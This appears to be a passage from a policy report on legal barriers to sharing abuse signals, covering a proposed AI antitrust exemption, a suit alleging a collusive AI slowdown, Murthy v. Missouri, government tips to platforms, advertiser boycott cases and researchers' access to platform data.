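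Neither report put the exemption into law. On 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final defence bill (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). At the start of December, lawmakers were still trying to add chip export restrictions to the bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The House version of the separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House, 2026), went to the Judiciary Committee. If Congress passes neither bill before the new members take their seats in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

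### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. He asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to a slowdown that would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite the public replies that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave to Amodei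 on the same day. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

The plaintiffs will have to show that replies to an essay amounted to an agreement, since several executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing to anything. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) described the case in November and did not mention a ruling.

The suit does not concern signals about scams, hackers or distillation. A subscriber would struggle to explain how he lost money because Anthropic gave OpenAI a list of suspicious network addresses. But the case shows the limits of government reassurance, because Woodward cannot stop customers like these four from suing even if he promises not to prosecute. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* treats private lawsuits as one of the risks of coordinated slowdowns, since a plaintiff can describe a slowdown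 as an agreement to restrict output.

### Do developers need an exemption?

The developers disagree. Amodei wants a narrow waiver. Google supports the July bill, and its head of government affairs, John Connell, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that it would give the industry "clear rules of the road". But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company did not need a waiver for its safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He was not speaking about distillation, so his view does not directly contradict Meserole's testimony, but it does suggest that a large company's lawyers can find some forms of cooperation that existing law allows.

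Supporters reply that most researchers never get that far. Just Security says employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason the companies don't work together more. A legal review takes time, and a small company may not be able to afford one. The claim is plausible, but the employees spoke off the record, and the article was written by people whose organisation advised the bill's sponsors. The bill's supporters also include Encode AI, an advocacy group, and Health-ISAC, through which health-care organisations exchange threat information, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026).

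Ferguson, however, suspects that large developers want both regulation and an antitrust exemption in order to keep smaller ones out. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share the concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

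Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing law can already deal with dangerous products and contains no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers can legally coordinate on safety more than the debate suggests.

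Most of this criticism concerns a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue one, which is far more than they need to exchange signals. Kanter thinks sharing technical signals is legal, and the bill's supporters mostly agree but want Congress to say so. Ferguson also wants clearer rules, and said the withdrawal of the old guidelines had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

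Congress could therefore separate the two parts of the bill. Protecting the exchange of technical signals would meet most of the need Meserole described and give large developers little help in keeping rivals out. Protecting joint delays and limits is much harder to justify without public oversight, because an agreement to hold back a dangerous model can look the same as an agreement to avoid competing.

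### When the recipient is a bank or a platform

Antitrust law should rarely prevent an AI developer from warning a bank. Section 1 can apply to agreements between companies that do not compete, but courts usually judge these under the rule of reason. If OpenAI tells a bank that scammers are using one of the bank's accounts, neither company gains a reason to charge more or offer less. The bank's reply about victims and losses also carries little antitrust risk. The July bill applies to almost any organisation outside the federal government, so it would cover exchanges with banks, but only for the six risks.

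Google, Meta and Microsoft are harder to classify because they run platforms and also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic in AI. When OpenAI told Meta about a scam compound in Cambodia, it was warning the owner of WhatsApp and also helping a rival developer. What OpenAI shares matters more than whether Meta is classed as a platform or a rival. A list of scammers' phone numbers is useful to WhatsApp's investigators and almost useless to Meta's AI salespeople, while a list of OpenAI's largest business customers in Asia would help the salespeople and be almost useless to the investigators.

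Companies can reduce the remaining risk by sending signals to a fraud or security team that has no part in pricing or product plans, and by letting each recipient decide for itself what to do. Lantern already leaves that decision to each member, which may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. A scheme that required every member to ban any user banned by one of them would look more like a boycott, which is what X accused a group of advertisers of organising.

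Distribution data can be sensitive if it is detailed enough. Meta and Google both sell advertising, so figures for what it cost to advertise to each audience and how many people clicked could reveal something about Meta's prices. The total views of a banned propaganda network would not reveal this. Antitrust law is therefore a poor explanation for the missing reach figures in developers' threat reports and the missing loss figures in the scam cases.

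### Commercial reasons for keeping quiet

No antitrust exemption would remove all of developers' reasons for withholding signals. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, although it treats antitrust fears as a central factor.

Two cases offer some evidence that antitrust law does not always stop rival developers that want to share signals about particular abusers. OpenAI gave Anthropic the tip that exposed the Kenyan influence campaign, and Anthropic gave other AI companies details of the dating-app studio that used their models. Neither company had a special exemption for this.

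Embarrassment may be one reason developers don't share information with rivals. A developer that asks rivals about 2,000 fraudulent accounts reveals that it failed to stop someone from opening them. A competitor could use this to win over a worried customer, and investors might ask how much of the developer's reported growth came from distillers.

Detection methods can also be trade secrets. Suppose Anthropic has found that distillers tend to ask for the same unusual kind of reasoning. To explain the signal fully, it would have to tell OpenAI which of Claude's abilities are most worth copying and how it detects the copying. It could send only the account details, but OpenAI would then have to trust Anthropic's reasons for suspecting those accounts without being able to check them.

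Sharing can also conflict with promises to customers. Businesses pay for AI services partly on the understanding that their prompts will stay private. If a developer mistook a law firm's bulk document review for distillation and sent the firm's details to two rivals, the rivals would learn the name of a large AI customer, and the developer could lose that customer even if it had broken no law.

Investigations cost money, too, and companies that contribute nothing can still benefit from them. If an investigation cost $900,000 and saved each of three developers $500,000, together they would gain $600,000, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $400,000. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to investigate. They could solve this by each paying $300,000 for a joint investigation through the Frontier Model Forum. Smaller developers outside the Forum would still benefit if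 the investigation drove the distillers out of business, but would suffer if the distillers moved to their models instead.

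## Lawsuits and inquiries that treat joint moderation as censorship

Antitrust law mainly affects what rivals tell one another. In the United States, organisations that share signals about political posts can also face claims that they are helping to censor lawful speech. So far these claims have been made against federal agencies, researchers and advertisers rather than AI developers. The dispute grew out of warnings that officials and researchers gave platforms about false claims and foreign influence operations around the 2020 election.

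### How the FBI sent tips to platforms

The FBI created its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. At first, platforms complained that the FBI asked for information without giving any, or offered classified material that few of their employees could read. From 2018, the FBI gave them unclassified details and asked for nothing in return.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice’s Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024) describes how the FBI and platforms exchanged information about foreign operatives. An intelligence agency first edited its information about an operative to protect its sources. The FBI then sent a platform the operative's account names, email addresses or internet addresses. The platform checked its records and decided whether the accounts broke its rules. If it found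 connected accounts, it could tell the FBI that a court order would produce more information, which sometimes gave the FBI new leads to share.

In the three months before the November 2020 election, the FBI held 29 meetings with 13 companies. It met each company separately so that companies would not hear about their competitors' problems. One video threatened voters and seemed to come from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. The FBI learned that Iranians had made the video and gave a platform technical details, which the platform used to find and remove it.

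FBI officials said they looked for foreign actors and did not monitor what people posted. But on 13 October 2020 the FBI sent six companies ten documents, seven of them about Iranian actors, with account names and hashtags the Iranians might use. Any American can use a hashtag, so it does not identify a suspected operative the way an account name does. The FBI had no specific policy on sharing such information with platforms until February 2024.

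### Flags on Americans' posts

Two other channels covered posts by Americans. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, forwarded other people's reports of false election claims to platforms, a practice it called "switchboarding". The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of four research organisations that included the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, collected "tickets" from its own analysts and outside partners about suspicious posts.

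| Sender | Recipient | What it sent | Whose posts it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Platforms | Account names, internet addresses and sometimes hashtags or themes | Foreign operatives', and some posts with false voting information |
| Platforms | FBI | Account records, usually under a court order | Suspected foreign operatives' |
| CISA | Platforms | Other people's reports of false election claims | Anyone's |
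| Election Integrity Partnership | Platforms, officials and the public | Analyses of suspicious posts | Largely Americans' |

*The Long Fuse*, by the Election Integrity Partnership, reports that 72 per cent of the group's tickets concerned claims that undermined confidence in the election result. The main repeat spreaders were verified accounts of partisan media, influencers and politicians, including President Trump. They were expressing political views under their own names, so the argument for exposing covert foreign operatives does not justify flagging their posts.

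### Murthy v. Missouri

In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials, alleging that they had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so the plaintiffs had to show that the government was responsible for the platforms' decisions. In July 2023 a federal judge found that it probably was and ordered several agencies to stop pressuring platforms. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that White House officials and the FBI had probably coerced platforms.

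On 26 June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict their posts. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun restricting some of the plaintiffs' posts before hearing from the officials.

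The Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment or how much encouragement makes the government responsible for a company's decision. Officials and platforms therefore still lack a clear rule for their conversations.

Jim Hoft, one of the plaintiffs, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit, pointed to a CISA spreadsheet of flagged posts. It showed that the Election Integrity Partnership, not CISA, had alerted Twitter to an article from his site, but it did not show whether Twitter did anything about the article. An outcome report would have included that information, which might have helped Hoft or helped the government answer him.

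### When does a tip become pressure?

Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented with two colleagues, thought White House officials had clearly coerced Facebook. The officials accused the company of "hiding the ball" on vaccine misinformation and said they were considering their "options on what to do about it". Facebook then tightened its rules. Alito argued that platforms are unusually easy to pressure because they depend on Section 230, fear antitrust suits and need the government's help abroad.

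Official pressure can also spread mistakes. Facebook removed posts suggesting that the coronavirus had leaked from a laboratory, and an executive later attributed this partly to pressure from the administration. The FBI and the Department of Energy have since judged a laboratory leak more likely. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might leak hacked material. Several then suppressed a report about Hunter Biden's laptop because they believed it came from such a leak, but the laptop was genuine. As with GIFCT's shared hashes, several companies can repeat the same error. Users may be able to appeal to the platform, but they may not know that an outsider flagged their post, and they have no obvious way to challenge that outsider.

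Defenders reply that platforms cannot find some covert campaigns on their own. Meta told reporters that sophisticated operatives sometimes plan a campaign elsewhere, so its investigators may learn of it only at the last minute. Government tips helped Meta disrupt Russian, Mexican and Iranian operations before the 2020 election, according to CyberScoop's *Ahead of 2024 election, Meta worries about lack of information*.

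There is also evidence that platforms made their own decisions. Facebook told the White House several times that a post did not break its rules. CISA typically promised in its messages that it would neither reward nor punish a company for its choice. The Supreme Court's majority said that many of the trial judge's factual findings appeared clearly wrong. For example, he cited a Twitter "process for censorship requests", but the record concerned a portal for reporting problems such as an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

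The strongest evidence of pressure comes from the White House's messages about COVID-19, while the FBI's tips about foreign accounts are the easiest form of sharing to defend. The Election Integrity Partnership is harder to judge because private researchers have their own right to tell a platform that a post breaks its rules, but that right matters less if officials use the researchers to do what officials are not allowed to do themselves. FIRE, a free-speech group, considers many government contacts with platforms constitutional but wants agencies to disclose them.

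### How the government channel closed

The litigation stopped more sharing than the judge had prohibited. Meta said the government stopped sending it tips about foreign interference in July 2023, the month of the judge's order, although the Sun Journal noted that the order specifically allowed officials to keep warning companies about such threats. The FBI told the Inspector General that it had ended its meetings with platforms because of the lawsuit.

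The Justice Department adopted a written procedure in February 2024, and the FBI planned to resume regular meetings with social media companies by the end of August, according to AllSides' *FBI To Resume Coordination With Social Media Companies*. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco promised companies "actionable intelligence" but said the companies would decide what to do with it (ABC News' *Justice Dept. says it's committed to sharing info about foreign election threats*).

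This revival ended on 5 February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the task force and limited criminal enforcement of the law on undeclared foreign agents, NBC Connecticut (2025) reported. In her memo, she cited more pressing priorities and the risk that officials would misuse their powers for political ends. The Justice Department also disbanded a team that seized Russian oligarchs' assets, Fortune (2025) reported.

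Other agencies made similar cuts that year. CISA suspended staff who had worked on election misinformation and ended funding for a centre that shared threat information with election offices. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. The office's predecessor had publicly warned in February 2024 about African Initiative, the Russian news agency that VIGINUM later tied to Stop News. In August the director of national intelligence announced plans to move the core work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center to other units.

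In March 2026 the government settled the Missouri case. The settlement bars the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA for ten years from threatening five platforms to make them suppress protected speech, according to Particle News. It covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official accounts.

The settlement does not restrict the FBI. It also lets the three agencies give platforms information that the platforms are "free to use as they wish", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The government could therefore send platforms the names of suspected Iranian accounts again. No court ordered it to close the task force.

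### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory lost much of its staff in 2023 and 2024. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, left in November 2023, and its research director, Renée DiResta, left in June 2024 after Stanford did not renew her contract. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the observatory would no longer study elections. Conservative groups had sued the observatory three times, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars defending it. A House committee led by Republican Jim Jordan had also subpoenaed documents and published students' names.

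Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said the observatory's work on child safety would continue. In a statement quoted by The Free Press, the observatory denied that Stanford had given in to outside pressure, but said its founding grants would soon run out. Outside pressure and the end of the grants may both have played a part, since lawsuits and subpoenas can make a project harder to fund.

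Jordan's committee alleged that the Election Integrity Partnership had let the government "launder its censorship activities". Stamos and DiResta said in a statement that the attacks on their research had "no merit", and accused House committee chairs of trying to suppress research that the First Amendment protects (NPR, 2024).

### X's suit against advertisers

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, wrote common standards for "brand safety", including a list of harmful content that advertisements should not appear beside. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several large companies. An advertiser may refuse to buy space on X for its own reasons, but X claimed that the companies had agreed with each other to withhold billions of dollars in advertising because X did not meet GARM's standards.

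GARM halted its work two days later because it could not afford to fight the case, Webster (2024) reported. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit against the advertisers on 26 March 2026, more than 19 months after GARM closed.

Boyle ruled that X had not suffered an antitrust injury, the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, because lost sales are not enough. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm for one of the defendants, quotes her as saying that X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X’s competitors over X". She dismissed the claims against that defendant with prejudice, so X cannot refile them. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that a similar suit by the video platform Rumble also failed, although that court left Rumble free to try again.

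The rulings do not establish that every shared standard is lawful. A customer who lost access to every leading AI model because the developers had agreed on joint bans might have a better claim than X.

### The FTC's inquiry into "tech censorship"

In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission asked the public for examples of technology companies limiting users' access to services because of what those users said or whom they supported. The main published results of its wider campaign concern advertising agencies.

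As a condition of Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of the rival advertising agency IPG, the FTC (2025) barred Omnicom from denying advertising to publishers because of their political views unless an individual client expressly asks it to. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, of adopting common brand-safety standards instead of competing. All three settled, and the FTC later announced a similar proposed order against a fifth agency, Havas.

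The settlements leave the FTC's legal theory largely untested. WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to PYMNTS's *Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts*. Boyle's ruling does not decide the matter either, because private plaintiffs must show an antitrust injury and the FTC need not. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* criticised the Omnicom order for ignoring the merger's more likely effects on competition.

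The FTC also demanded documents from Media Matters, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which track misinformation. A federal judge blocked the investigation of Media Matters, calling it a "straightforward First Amendment violation", The Washington Times (2026) reported. The FTC withdrew all three demands in April 2026 after settling with the agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

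The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a signal-sharing scheme such as GIFCT or Lantern. Its reasoning could still make a scheme's lawyers wary of shared rules on political content. Signals about child-abuse material carry less of this risk because the material is illegal whatever the offender's politics.

### What outside researchers can still measure

Platforms have also made it harder for researchers to measure reach independently. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, shows how many views public posts received, which CrowdTangle generally did not. But users must apply for access, and most journalists don't qualify.

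X ended free access to its data feed in 2023 and forbids scraping its website without permission. Anyone can still read the view count on a single public post, as OpenAI did for the Rybar-linked tweets. Tracking the roughly 1,000 fake accounts in the Malaysian case would be expensive, and public view counts would not show which viewers were real.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers ask the largest platforms and search engines directly for public data. The Weizenbaum Institute found that in the first year platforms stalled requests and supplied poor data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

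Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to ask a national regulator to approve access to private data, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users. Those records could help show how an operation's posts reached real people. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had received any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). That month the European Commission met platforms to prepare for the first approved requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

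One team applied for TikTok data on the day the process opened and waited about 80 working days for a rejection, although two of its members had taken part in a pilot on data access. The regulator found that the application failed five of seven conditions, including proof that the team could keep the data secure (DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026)). LKM Company had registered about 70 fake news sites in less time than the team waited for the decision.

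Even a faster process would leave out many of the operations that AI developers report, because the research must concern risks within the EU. A study of French-language propaganda aimed at voters in Paris could qualify, but probably not a study of the Malaysian platform's effect on Malaysian voters.

### What is known about AI developers

Platforms, researchers and advertisers bore the documented losses from these disputes. Meta stopped receiving government tips, and GARM closed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that a lawsuit or inquiry made it stop sharing signals about influence operations. OpenAI published its first threat report seven months after the tips to Meta stopped, and developers and platforms have continued to exchange leads. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) still includes a section on sharing threat indicators.

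Developers may have lost information indirectly. Some of OpenAI's investigations began with leads from Meta or university researchers. If platforms receive fewer government tips and universities avoid studying elections, developers will probably receive fewer leads. No published figures show whether this has happened.

A developer's lawyers might also discourage it from warning platforms about a domestic political campaign. *Murthy* concerned government officials, so a developer that warns a platform on its own initiative has little reason to fear a First Amendment claim. The risk would be greater if an official had asked for the warning.

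Anthropic published accounts of nine influence operations in September 2026 and did not credit a US government tip in any of them. It may have received no tips, or it may have chosen not to mention them. If developers reported each year how many cases began with government tips, outsiders could see whether the closure of the federal offices had affected that number.
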